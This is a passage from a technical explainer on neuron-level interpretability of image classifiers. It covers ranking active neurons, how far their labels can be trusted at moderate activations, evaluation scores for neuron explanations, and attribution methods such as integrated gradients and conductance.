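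The averages also depend on the dataset. In a collection of street photographs, the wheels neuron might average 3.5 instead of 1.0. Its excess would then be only 0.5, and it would drop from first place to fourth even if the other averages stayed the same. Both are valid baselines for the fire engine, but the 1.0 comes from pictures of all kinds and the 3.5 from street scenes, so anyone who publishes a rescaled list should say which images the averages came from.

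Ratios are also misleading when the average is close to zero. A neuron with an average of 0.001 and an activation of 0.05 would have a ratio of 50 and replace ladders at the top of the list, even though it hardly fired. Requiring a minimum activation solves this, but adds another threshold to choose.

### Ranking rules and the length of the list

Lengerich and Konam's group tried six ranking rules on their person classifier. Four came from an earlier method, APPLE, which ranks a neuron by the sum or variance of either its activation map or its weights to the next layer. All maps within a layer have the same size, so the sum ranks neurons as the mean does. The other two rules use 50 copies of the photograph, each with slight random noise. One ranks neurons higher if their activation rises or falls with the network's output across the copies, and the other ranks them higher if their activation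 stays stable.

To judge a rule, Lengerich and colleagues collected the image patches that activated its top neurons and trained a small separate network to recognise people from these patches alone. They report the following accuracies, averaged over five test images:

| Ranking rule | Top 5 patches | Top 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | 0.734 | 0.862 |
| Variance of activations | 0.711 | 0.857 |
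| Sum of weights | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Variance of weights | 0.787 | **0.948** |
| Correlation with output | 0.705 | 0.931 |
| Stability under noise | **0.940** | 0.901 |

The best rule for a list of 5 neurons isn't the best rule for a list of 20, but with only five test images, the small differences may be chance. More seriously, the test can't show which neurons were behind the decision on a particular image. The two rules based on weights pick the same neurons for every image, yet one of them comes first in the right-hand column, so the test evidently gives high scores to neurons that respond to people in general.

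The length of the list is arbitrary. A list of five covers about 0.2% of the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50. Stopping there may lose little if the activations fall steeply after the fifth neuron, but if they decline slowly, the sixth is almost as relevant as the fifth. Showing the activations next to the explanations lets the reader see which is the case.

### Adding explanations and locations

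Looking up the explanations is simple because each neuron has the same explanation for every photograph, but this assumes that each neuron has a definite function to describe. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) disputes this, arguing that some neurons are redundant or suggest misleading concepts, and that describing them can give a false idea of what drives a decision. A list could include such neurons but leave their explanations blank or mark them as unexplained. Omitting them without saying so would move less active neurons up and make the list look more complete than it is.

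Several neurons may also share an explanation. If three of the top five are explained as "wheels", the list can include the word three times, or merge the three entries and make room for two more features. Merging makes the list more varied, but it hides that most of the strongest neurons respond to the same thing.

The last step is to recover where in the image the neuron was active, which pooling removed. In the last block of ResNet-50, each of the 49 positions corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an enlarged map shows the location only coarsely. The location is also approximate because a neuron there draws on an area wider than the photograph. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a labelling tool operated by a language model. For each image, the tool returns an activation, a heat map, a small grid of whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the position of the peak, so the model receives the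 location as numbers as well as a picture.

Some layers already give one number per neuron, so they have no activation map to enlarge. Zaigrajew and colleagues skip the pooling step for these layers, which include the one they study in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A list from such a layer can identify features but can't show where they are in the image.

### Published displays of active neurons

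The best-known display of this kind is the semantic dictionary in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). The user points at a place in a photograph and sees the InceptionV1 neurons that fired there, sorted by activation. For a picture of a Labrador, the entries include neurons for floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. Because the display ranks neurons at one position at a time, it doesn't need to reduce each neuron's activation map to a mean or a maximum.

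The entries are pictures instead of words. For each neuron, a program generates an image that activates it strongly, which avoids some of the unrelated objects that happen to appear in photographs, such as the cats in cartons. Olah and colleagues also argue that words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them. A written list would probably label them all "floppy ears". But readers have to interpret the pictures themselves, and two readers may interpret the same picture differently.

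Another display in the same work selects channels by their estimated contribution to the class score. Pointing at a channel brings up a heat map of where it fired and a list of the classes it supports. Olah and colleagues warn that going through the many channels with slight effects would take hours. They also warn that summarising a layer by position or by channel can leave out important information. They chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seem unusually meaningful, so these displays may be harder to read for other networks.

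*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) analyzes whole classes instead of single photographs. It combines activations over many images and draws the most active neurons as points, with labels such as "scales" and "fish", joined by lines for their strongest connections. This shows what is typical of a class, so it would not show when the network classified one photograph for an unusual reason.

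*ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) describes a later tool that labels neurons with words. A user uploads a photograph and gets a bar chart of labelled neurons from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2. Each label has an error margin, based on how often the neuron also fires on pictures that don't match the label. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) estimates this margin with pictures from Google Images, using the labels as search terms. In a street scene, "road" and "cross_walk" have low error margins, while "automobile" is less certain.

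An error margin concerns the match between a neuron and its label, so Dalal and Hitzler go too far when they present these margins as a way to gauge the network's confidence in its predictions. The network could be almost certain that a photograph shows a street while the label "automobile" remains doubtful, or the other way round.

Ahn, Kim and Kim show two lists of neurons side by side, one for the photograph and one for the predicted class in general. They rank the neurons by an estimate of how much the output would change without them, and add example images and coloured regions. For the tench, the same neuron is first on both lists. Neuron 1246 is second for the photograph and third for the class, and neuron 1480 is third for the photograph but missing from the class list. The reader can therefore see which features are usual for a tench and which are specific to this photograph. But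 the estimate ignores whether the output would rise or fall, so a neuron that lowered the score could rank as high as one that raised it.

Ahn and colleagues also turn each list into a heat map and measure how similar the two maps are. For one misclassified photograph, the similarity was 0.19 with the map of the predicted class and 0.47 with the map of the correct class. They caught more errors by flagging predictions with low similarity than by flagging those with low softmax probability. This suggests that such lists could help detect errors even if they don't explain the decision. A list ranked by activation alone may not work as well, since their maps weight each neuron by its estimated effect.

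### Finding features worth testing

An activation list can suggest hypotheses to test. If "ladders" appears high on the list for a photograph without a ladder, the neuron may have misfired on a railing, or its explanation may be wrong. If "road surface" keeps appearing for photographs of fire engines, the network may rely partly on the road. Someone can test this by replacing the road with grass in a few photographs and checking whether the "fire engine" score falls. This test works even if the list doesn't faithfully show how the network decides, because the evidence comes from the edited photographs.

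In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and their co-authors were comparing the features that support "grey whale" and "great white shark" in InceptionV1 when they noticed one that looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

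They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40% of images, and in about half when the best corner and size were chosen for each image. A patch might also work merely by covering part of the original object, so they compared the results with those from patches of random noise.

The display arranged features by their estimated effect on the two classes being compared, so it also gave some indication of how strong an effect to expect. Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", but closer to the middle than the features in the other examples, and pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered its original score less than the edits in those examples did. A plain activation list contains no such estimate, so more of the suspicions based on it will probably be wrong,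 but each one takes only a few edited photographs to check.

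## How far an explanation can be trusted at a given activation

Someone who finds "ladders" on an activation list will usually infer from the neuron's activation level that the photograph shows a ladder. This is probably right if all of the neuron's top examples show ladders and the photograph activates it just as strongly. But few new photographs activate a neuron that strongly, and the top examples don't show what usually produces half or a quarter of that activation.

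### What a moderate activation implies

Suppose that 1% of all images show a ladder. The ladder neuron's activation exceeds 2.0 on 80% of those images and on 4% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an image shows the feature ($F$) if the neuron passes this level ($A$):

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A \mid F)\,P(F) + P(A \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.99} \approx 0.17$$

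Out of 10,000 images, 100 show a ladder, and 80 of these activate the neuron above 2.0. So do 396 of the 9,900 other images, which means that only 80 of the 476 images above 2.0 show a ladder. An activation above 2.0 is some evidence of a ladder, since it raises the chance of one from 1% to 17%, but a reader who assumed that every such image showed a ladder would be wrong about five times out of six.

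The 17% also hides a large difference between strong and moderate activations. Suppose the activation exceeds 6.0 on 40% of the images with a ladder and on 0.1% of the rest:

| Activation | Images with a ladder | Images without | Chance of a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 6.0 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 2.0 to 6.0 | 40 | 386 | 9% |
| below 2.0 | 20 | 9,504 | 0.2% |

The top examples all come from the first row, where "ladders" looks like an excellent explanation. In the second row, the same explanation is wrong for ten out of eleven images.

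The chance also depends on how common the feature is. If 20% of the images showed ladders, as they might in a collection from building sites, 83% of the images with an activation above 2.0 would show one, even though the neuron itself hasn't changed.

### Firing without the named feature

These numbers are invented, but real neurons can fire even more often when the feature in their explanation is absent. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tested explanations for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of their scene classifier. They used each explanation as a search term on Google Images and ran the images they found through the network. Neuron 1, whose explanation was "cross_walk", fired on 88.7% of 186 crosswalk images and on 28.9% of the images found with the other explanations.

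An explanation counted as confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of the matching images, however often it fired on others, so a neuron that fired on every image would confirm any explanation. On held-out images, neuron 1's activation averaged 4.17 when the image showed a crosswalk and 0.67 when it did not, a difference far too large to be chance. This shows that crosswalks tend to raise the activation, but a reader of the list needs to infer a crosswalk from the activation. If 5% of photographs show a crosswalk, the neuron's firing rates on the two groups imply that only 14% of the photographs that activate it show one.

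Here any activation above zero counted as firing. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* breaks the false activations down by level, as a share of each neuron's maximum. These are the percentages of images without the named feature that passed each level:

| Explanation | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| central reservation (neuron 43) | 85.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 | 2.9 |
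| building (neuron 0) | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| skyscraper (neuron 54) | 70.4 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| buffet (neuron 62) | 32.7 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

An activation just above zero in neuron 43 is almost worthless as evidence of a central reservation, but an activation above 60% of the neuron's maximum is much better evidence. Requiring several neurons to fire together also reduces false positives. Three neurons with the explanation "skyscraper" each fired on more than half of the images without a skyscraper, but all three fired together on only 29.1% of those images.

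The paper misreads these percentages, however. Neuron 62 passes the 20% level on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and the paper concludes that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the error rate is the share of detections that come from buffet-free images, which also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 2% of images show a buffet. The neuron fires at all on only 83.6% of buffet images, so it passes the 20% level on at most 83.6% of them. By Bayes' rule, at least about 88% of detections at this level are then wrong.

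The rate of false activations also depends on the images. The same paper repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the dataset on which the network was trained, after crowd workers had added missing labels. The rates were mostly lower than on Google's images, but the crosswalk neuron passed 40% of its maximum on 9.8% of the ADE20K images without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5% of such images from Google. Street scenes are common in ADE20K, and other parts of a road may activate the neuron.

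### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Weak evidence from moderate activations would matter less if only the strongest activations affected the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this by ablating every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, and running the network on ImageNet's validation images. They define the impact of neuron $k$ on an image $x$ as

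$$I_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(G_k(x) - H_k(x)\big)$$

The first term, $G_k(x)$, is what the neuron adds to the number of correct predictions, as a share of the network's total. For a single image, it is zero unless ablating the neuron changes whether the prediction is correct. The second term, $H_k(x)$, is what the neuron adds to the loss, a penalty for giving the true class a low probability, again as a share of the total. A positive impact means the network does better on this image with the neuron than without it.

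They then sort the $N$ images from the highest activation to the lowest. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that falls on the first fraction $\beta$ of them:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would have a Top Impact of 10%. The averages for ResNet-50 were:

| Most activating images | First layer | Last block | All layers |
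|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images MILAN uses to explain a neuron account for 0.258% of the neuron's effect on average, and the 100 images CLIP-Dissect uses account for 1.5%. Even the top tenth of images accounts for less than a third of the total effect.

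Each top image still matters more than an average one. The top 15 have about 8.6 times their proportional share of the impact, and the top 100 have about 7.6 times theirs. In the first layer, the figure for the top 15 falls to 1.8. Explaining a neuron by its strongest images is therefore easier to defend near the output, though even in the last block those images account for only a small part of the impact.

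Top Impact probably makes the effect look somewhat more evenly spread than it is. Many neurons are active on almost every image, so setting one to zero removes its usual background activation as well as any response to a particular feature. Some of the impact on moderately activating images may come from losing that background. The measure also uses absolute values, so it counts harmful and helpful effects in the same way.

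### Explanations for the whole range of activations

For some neurons, an explanation based on the top images doesn't fit moderate activations, because these don't come from fainter examples of the same feature. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it fires on dogs and similar animals. An explanation written from its top examples would put "snow" on the activation list for a photograph of a dog on a sofa. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different levels, so an explanation from its top examples would be less misleading.

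Oikarinen and Weng propose describing such neurons with a linear explanation, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts. With invented weights, one for neuron 136 might be

$$\text{activation} \approx 3.0 \times P(\text{snow} \mid x) + 1.0 \times P(\text{dog} \mid x)$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the image $x$ shows the concept. An activation near 3.0 suggests snow, and one near 1.0 is more likely to come from a dog. The formula doesn't settle the matter, because a faint or doubtful patch of snow could also produce 1.0. But it warns the reader that "snow" isn't the only candidate.

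Finding the concepts and weights starts with recording the neuron's activation and the probability of each concept for every probe image. The probabilities come from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. A regression that favours few concepts selects candidates. A search then adds the most useful remaining candidate at each step, until the next one would improve the correlation between predicted and real activations by less than 0.02 or the explanation contains ten concepts. In the last block of ResNet-50, the explanations contained between four and five concepts on average.

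They judge these and older explanations by simulation, a method that earlier work had used on language models:

1. Give a second model the explanation and a set of new images, but not the neuron's activations.
2. Have it predict the activation on each image from the explanation alone.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The new images are a random fifth of the probe images, so they cover all levels of activation. The comparison takes two forms. One is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The other, called the ablation score, replaces the neuron's activation with the prediction and measures how far the network's loss $L$ moves from its original value. It compares this with the change from replacing the activation with its average:

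$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x) - L_{\text{original}}(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{average}}(x) - L_{\text{original}}(x)|}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the neuron's average scores 0. For the last block of ResNet-50 the results were:

| Explanations from | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
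| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanations (labels) | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanations (SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Linear explanations did clearly better than the others, but even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.377 means the predictions account for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Part of the SigLIP version's advantage comes from the simulator, which is also a SigLIP model. With a CLIP model as the simulator, its correlation fell to 0.296, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.173.

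A good explanation can still score low if the simulator fails to recognise a concept in the image. Oikarinen and Weng think that much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation. Scores also vary widely between neurons. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, some neurons had correlations above 0.9, so a reader could rely on their explanations far more than the average suggests. An activation list would be more informative if it included a score for each explanation.

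### Scores that can't detect a bad explanation

Such a score is only useful if it falls when the explanation gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a small example that common scores fail this requirement. A neuron fires on pets and nothing else, and the probe set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four candidate explanations get these scores:

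| Explanation | Share of firing images that show it | Share of images showing it that fire | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron activates for all pets and nothing else. Every image that activates it fits both "pet" and "animal", so the share of activating images that fit the explanation is the same for both. The share of images fitting the explanation that activate the neuron is also the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only intersection over union (IoU) is higher for "pet" than for all three alternatives. When researchers ask people whether an explanation fits a neuron's top examples, they measure only the first share, so an explanation that is too general can get a perfect score.

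Oikarinen and colleagues applied two sanity checks to 18 scores for neuron explanations, using neurons from vision and language models. The first check takes the images that have the correct label for a neuron and removes the label from a random half of them, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The second adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU and two other scores passed. The share of a neuron's top examples that match the explanation, which people estimate by looking at those examples, didn't fall for any neuron when random images received the label.

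Most failures occurred because most features are rare, and some scores depend mainly on the many images that neither show the feature nor activate the neuron. Plain accuracy is the clearest example, since an explanation can match the neuron's activity on almost every image just because the feature is absent and the neuron is inactive.

An explanation can be too specific or too general. If a neuron fires on all cats but its explanation is "black cat", the activation list will often name something that isn't in the image. If the explanation is "animal", the list will be correct but less informative than it could be. An explanation as general as "object" is true of nearly every photograph, so a reader learns nothing from seeing it in the list. A useful explanation must therefore be true more often when the neuron fires than when it doesn't.

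Bai and colleagues found that labeling every neuron "depictions" beat the real explanation methods in a comparison with human annotators. That comparison didn't use the neurons' activations, so it didn't test whether a label helps predict when a neuron will fire. A label that is the same for every neuron can't help predict which of them will fire on a photograph.

An explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored LINE's explanations for 100 neurons of ResNet-50 in two ways. The first compared generated pictures of each concept with a set of control images. The average AUC was 0.97, meaning that a picture of the concept activated the neuron more than a control image did in an average of 97% of pairs. The second used ordinary photographs, where the correlation between the neuron's activation and SigLIP's rating of how well the explanation fits the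 image was only 0.08. CLIP-Dissect's explanations scored 0.87 and 0.03 on the same two measures.

The two results are compatible. A clear picture of the named concept nearly always activates the neuron strongly, but most of the variation in its activation on ordinary photographs comes from other things. AUC is also one of the scores that failed the sanity checks, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. The correlation is more relevant for moderate activations, though it too depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept.

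### How many images an explanation needs

A good score can be wrong by chance if it comes from too few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score on the probe images can differ from its true value. Like Bouanani and colleagues, they use "faithful" to mean only that an explanation matches the neuron's activations.

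Applied to the share of firing images that show a concept, their result gives a margin of error of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\,|C| / \delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of probe images on which the neuron fires, $|C|$ is the number of concepts the method chooses from, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds the margin. With 100 firing images and a risk of 5%, the margin for one concept fixed in advance is 14 percentage points. If the method instead picks the best of 20,000 words, the margin grows to 26 points, because some of those words will fit the sample by luck. With 500 firing images and the same 20,000 words, it is 12 points. These are worst-case margins, so the actual error will usually be smaller. But they assume a random sample, so they don't apply to a neuron's top examples, which are selected for high activation.

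One of their simulations shows how a score can be estimated precisely and still mislead. A concept appears in 0.1% of images, and the simulated neuron fires on 5% of all images, including 90% of those with the concept. The neuron and the concept agree on 95% of images, and of the five scores compared, this agreement needed the fewest images to estimate accurately. But only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron show the concept, so anyone who inferred the concept from an activation would be wrong about 98% of the time.

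Yan and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation is stable by rerunning the method on many resampled versions of the probe set. This produces a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. An entry on an activation list might then be "ladders, scaffolding or railings" instead of "ladders". The longer entry is less tidy, but it shows how much the choice of word depended on the particular probe images.

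More images from the same source can't correct every mistake in an explanation. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to markings used by one hospital. If every probe image with an opacity also has the markings, the wrong explanation will fit perfectly, however many images there are. Determining whether the neuron responds to the opacity or the markings requires images in which only one of them appears.

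### Generated and edited images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests each explanation on newly generated images. It first sets aside neurons whose strongest activations aren't much higher than their median, since these may have no definite function. For the others, it groups the top examples by similarity, proposes concepts for each group and uses an image generator to draw them. The activation rate is the share of these generated images that activate the neuron strongly. For neuron 162 of ResNet-18, the method proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the method kept only the coat explanation.

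In the layer before the logits of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for the new method's concepts, 58% for CLIP-Dissect's and 46% for MILAN's. The comparison is biased towards the new method, which rejects concepts that fail the same kind of test. But the older methods' low rates are still a concern, because an explanation is probably wrong or too broad if pictures of the concept often fail to activate the neuron.

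A high activation rate on images of a concept doesn't show that the concept is present whenever the neuron fires. In the ladder example, if the neuron exceeded 2.0 on every image with a ladder instead of 80% of them, the chance that an activation above 2.0 meant a ladder would rise only from 17% to 20%. Keeping that rate at 80% but cutting the rate on images without ladders from 4% to 1% would raise the chance to 45%. For rare features, false activations matter much more than missed ones, and they can be found only by testing images without the concept.

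Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some of LINE's explanations by using an image-editing model to remove the named object from real photographs while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. When the model removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activation of the corresponding neuron dropped almost to zero. Altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third neuron. These edits link the activation to the object in a particular photograph, which a correlation does not do.

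The examples cover only a few neurons, with no overall success rate. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts, which made it unclear whether the explanation or the editing was at fault. LINE had also chosen the explanations for their strong activations, so the examples don't show how the test would turn out at moderate activations.

### Checking a moderate activation

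To justify reading a moderate activation as the presence of a feature, someone would have to test the explanation at that level. A direct test takes four steps:

1. Collect many images of the same kind as the photograph in question.
2. Pick a random sample of those that activate the neuron about as strongly as the photograph does.
3. Ask people who don't know the activations to mark which images show the feature.
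4. Compare the result with the share of images showing the feature in a random sample of the whole collection.

"Ladders" is a reasonable reading if 85% of the images at this level show a ladder, compared with 1% of the collection, but not if only 9% do, as in the invented example. The comparison in the last step rules out explanations such as "object", which would pass the third step at any level.

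By the formula of Yan and colleagues, 185 images are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at a risk of 5%. Testing all 2048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 at five levels each would take about 1.9 million judgements. But a list of five neurons needs only one level per neuron, or 925 judgements, plus those for the comparison. A model such as SigLIP could do the marking with less effort, but it would make errors of its own.

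A reader can check whether a single photograph shows a ladder, but not whether the ladder made the neuron fire. The crosswalk neuron fired on 88.7% of images with a crosswalk and 28.9% of images without one. If its other triggers are equally common in both groups, about a third of the crosswalk images that activated it would have done so without the crosswalk. The carton neuron could also pass the four-step test with the explanation "cat", because so many pictures of cartons also show cats.

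Erasing the object from the image tests whether the neuron was responding to it. If the activation stays the same after someone erases the cat, the neuron was responding to something else, even though the list correctly named an animal in the picture. If the activation drops, and erasing other objects of similar size has little effect, the cat was at least part of what made the neuron fire.

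## Measuring what an active neuron contributes to the class score

A list of activations leaves out the weights that connect each neuron to the class scores. These weights are easy to include for the last layer before the logits, but in earlier layers a neuron's contribution has to be estimated.

### Activation times weight

Take the six neurons from the fire engine photograph again. Suppose their weights for "fire engine" and for a rival class, "school bus", are as follows, and both biases are zero:

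| Neuron | Activation | Weight for "fire engine" | Weight for "school bus" | Added to "fire engine" | Added to "school bus" | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road surface | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| wheels | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| large windows | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 1.8 | −3.0 |
| red painted metal | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | +3.0 |
| ladders | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
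| yellow surfaces | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.7** | **3.7** | **+2.0** |

"Fire engine" beats "school bus" by a margin of 2.0, but none of the three most active neurons contributes to that margin. The top two, for road surface and wheels, add the same amount to both classes, and the third, for windows, lowers the margin by 3.0. The margin comes from the neurons for red metal and ladders, which are only fourth and fifth by activation.

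Multiplying activations by the outgoing weights also puts neurons' contributions on a common scale, because an inverse change in a neuron's outgoing weights cancels any rescaling of its activations.

### The choice of baseline

The table measures each contribution from a baseline of zero, as if the alternative to this photograph were a network in which no neuron fired. Another option is the neuron's average over a dataset. For a predicted class $c$, a rival $r$ and a baseline activation $a'_k$, the contribution of neuron $k$ to the margin is

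$$C_k = (w_{c,k} - w_{r,k})\,(a_k - a'_k)$$

With the dataset averages from the earlier example, the results are:

| Neuron | Difference in weights | Activation minus average | Contribution from zero | Contribution from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road surface | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| wheels | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| large windows | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| red painted metal | +1.5 | 1.5 | +3.0 | +2.25 |
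| ladders | +2.0 | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| yellow surfaces | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0 | +1.6 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.0** | **+3.65** |

An image with average activations would have a margin of −1.65, so the network would label it a school bus. The contributions now add up to 3.65 because they cover the full change from −1.65 to 2.0. The yellow neuron contributes 1.6 of this even though it didn't fire, because yellow surfaces usually count in favour of "school bus" and their absence is evidence for "fire engine".

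Both columns are correct, but they compare the photograph with different baselines. A typical photograph of a school bus would be a third reasonable choice. If the yellow neuron averaged 4.0 on such photographs, its contribution would be +8.0, larger than any in the table.

### The choice of target

The target is the output that the contributions are meant to explain. With a baseline of zero, the wheels neuron contributes 2.0 to the "fire engine" logit, as much as the ladders neuron. It contributes nothing to the margin over "school bus", but it would contribute +4.0 to the margin over "fire hydrant" if that class had a weight of −0.5 for wheels. The wheels therefore help to distinguish a fire engine from a hydrant but not from a bus.

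Contributions to a single logit are also partly arbitrary. Suppose someone adds 0.5 to the road neuron's weight for every class. All the logits for this photograph rise by 2.5, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. Yet the road neuron's contribution to the "fire engine" logit rises from 0.5 to 3.0, which puts it at the top of the list, while its contribution to the margin is still zero. The margin is therefore the safer target for explaining why one class beat another.

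### Activation times gradient

A neuron in an earlier layer has no fixed weight for each class. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the target $y$ changes when the neuron's activation changes very slightly and the other neurons in its layer stay the same. It takes the place of the weight in the formula:

$$C_k = (a_k - a'_k)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}$$

In the last layer, the gradient of a logit is the weight itself, so this gives the same answer as before. A channel's contribution is the sum of the results at all positions of its map. The calculation takes little compute, since one forward pass gives the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients.

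But a gradient describes only small changes around the current activation, while a contribution concerns the whole distance from the baseline. In the following examples the score depends on a single neuron with a baseline of zero, so that neuron accounts for the entire change:

| How the score changes as the activation rises | Score | Activation $a$ | Actual change | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
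|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises, then stays flat | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$ | 2.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| stays flat, then rises | $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ | 1.1 | +0.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| rises, then falls | $a - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the score that rises and then stays flat. The neuron raised the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient at an activation of 2.0 is zero, so the neuron appears to have contributed nothing. The estimate is eleven times too large in one of the other two examples and has the wrong sign in the other. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) warns of both errors.

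Using the softmax probability as the target can make the flat region worse. For two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. Every neuron's contribution to the probability then looks tiny, even though some neurons must have raised it to that level. Using the logit or the margin as the target avoids this particular problem.

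### Integrated gradients and conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution, called integrated gradients, is to measure the gradient at many points on the way from a baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$. The baseline is usually a black image. The photograph fades in step by step, and at each step the method records how sensitive the output $F$ is to each pixel. The contribution of pixel $i$ is its average gradient along the way, times the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

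$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this usually came within 5% of the exact result.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended the method from pixels to neurons, and called the result conductance. It counts only the part of the effect that passes through neuron $k$:

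$$\text{Cond}_k = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{d a_k}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derived the shorter form on the right, which is easier to follow. As the photograph fades in, the neuron's activation changes a little at each step. Conductance multiplies each change by the gradient at that step and adds up the products. Suppose the neuron whose score rises and then falls has an activation that goes from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. The gradient is +1 in the first two steps and −1 in the last, so the conductance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the actual change in the score.

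Conductance also depends on the baseline. If a neuron for dark areas fires just as strongly on the black image as on a photograph taken at night, and stays at that level along the path between them, its conductance is zero however much the score depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A black image or a noise image would qualify. A photograph of something else could also have a score near zero, but the contributions would then partly reflect what that photograph shows.

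Averaging the contributions over many baselines avoids relying on a single one. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the averaged contributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines. In the last layer, using the baselines' average activations as a single baseline gives the same result. In earlier layers it generally doesn't, because the later layers aren't linear, so the score at the average activations can differ from the average score.

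### What completeness guarantees

A method is complete if its contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline:

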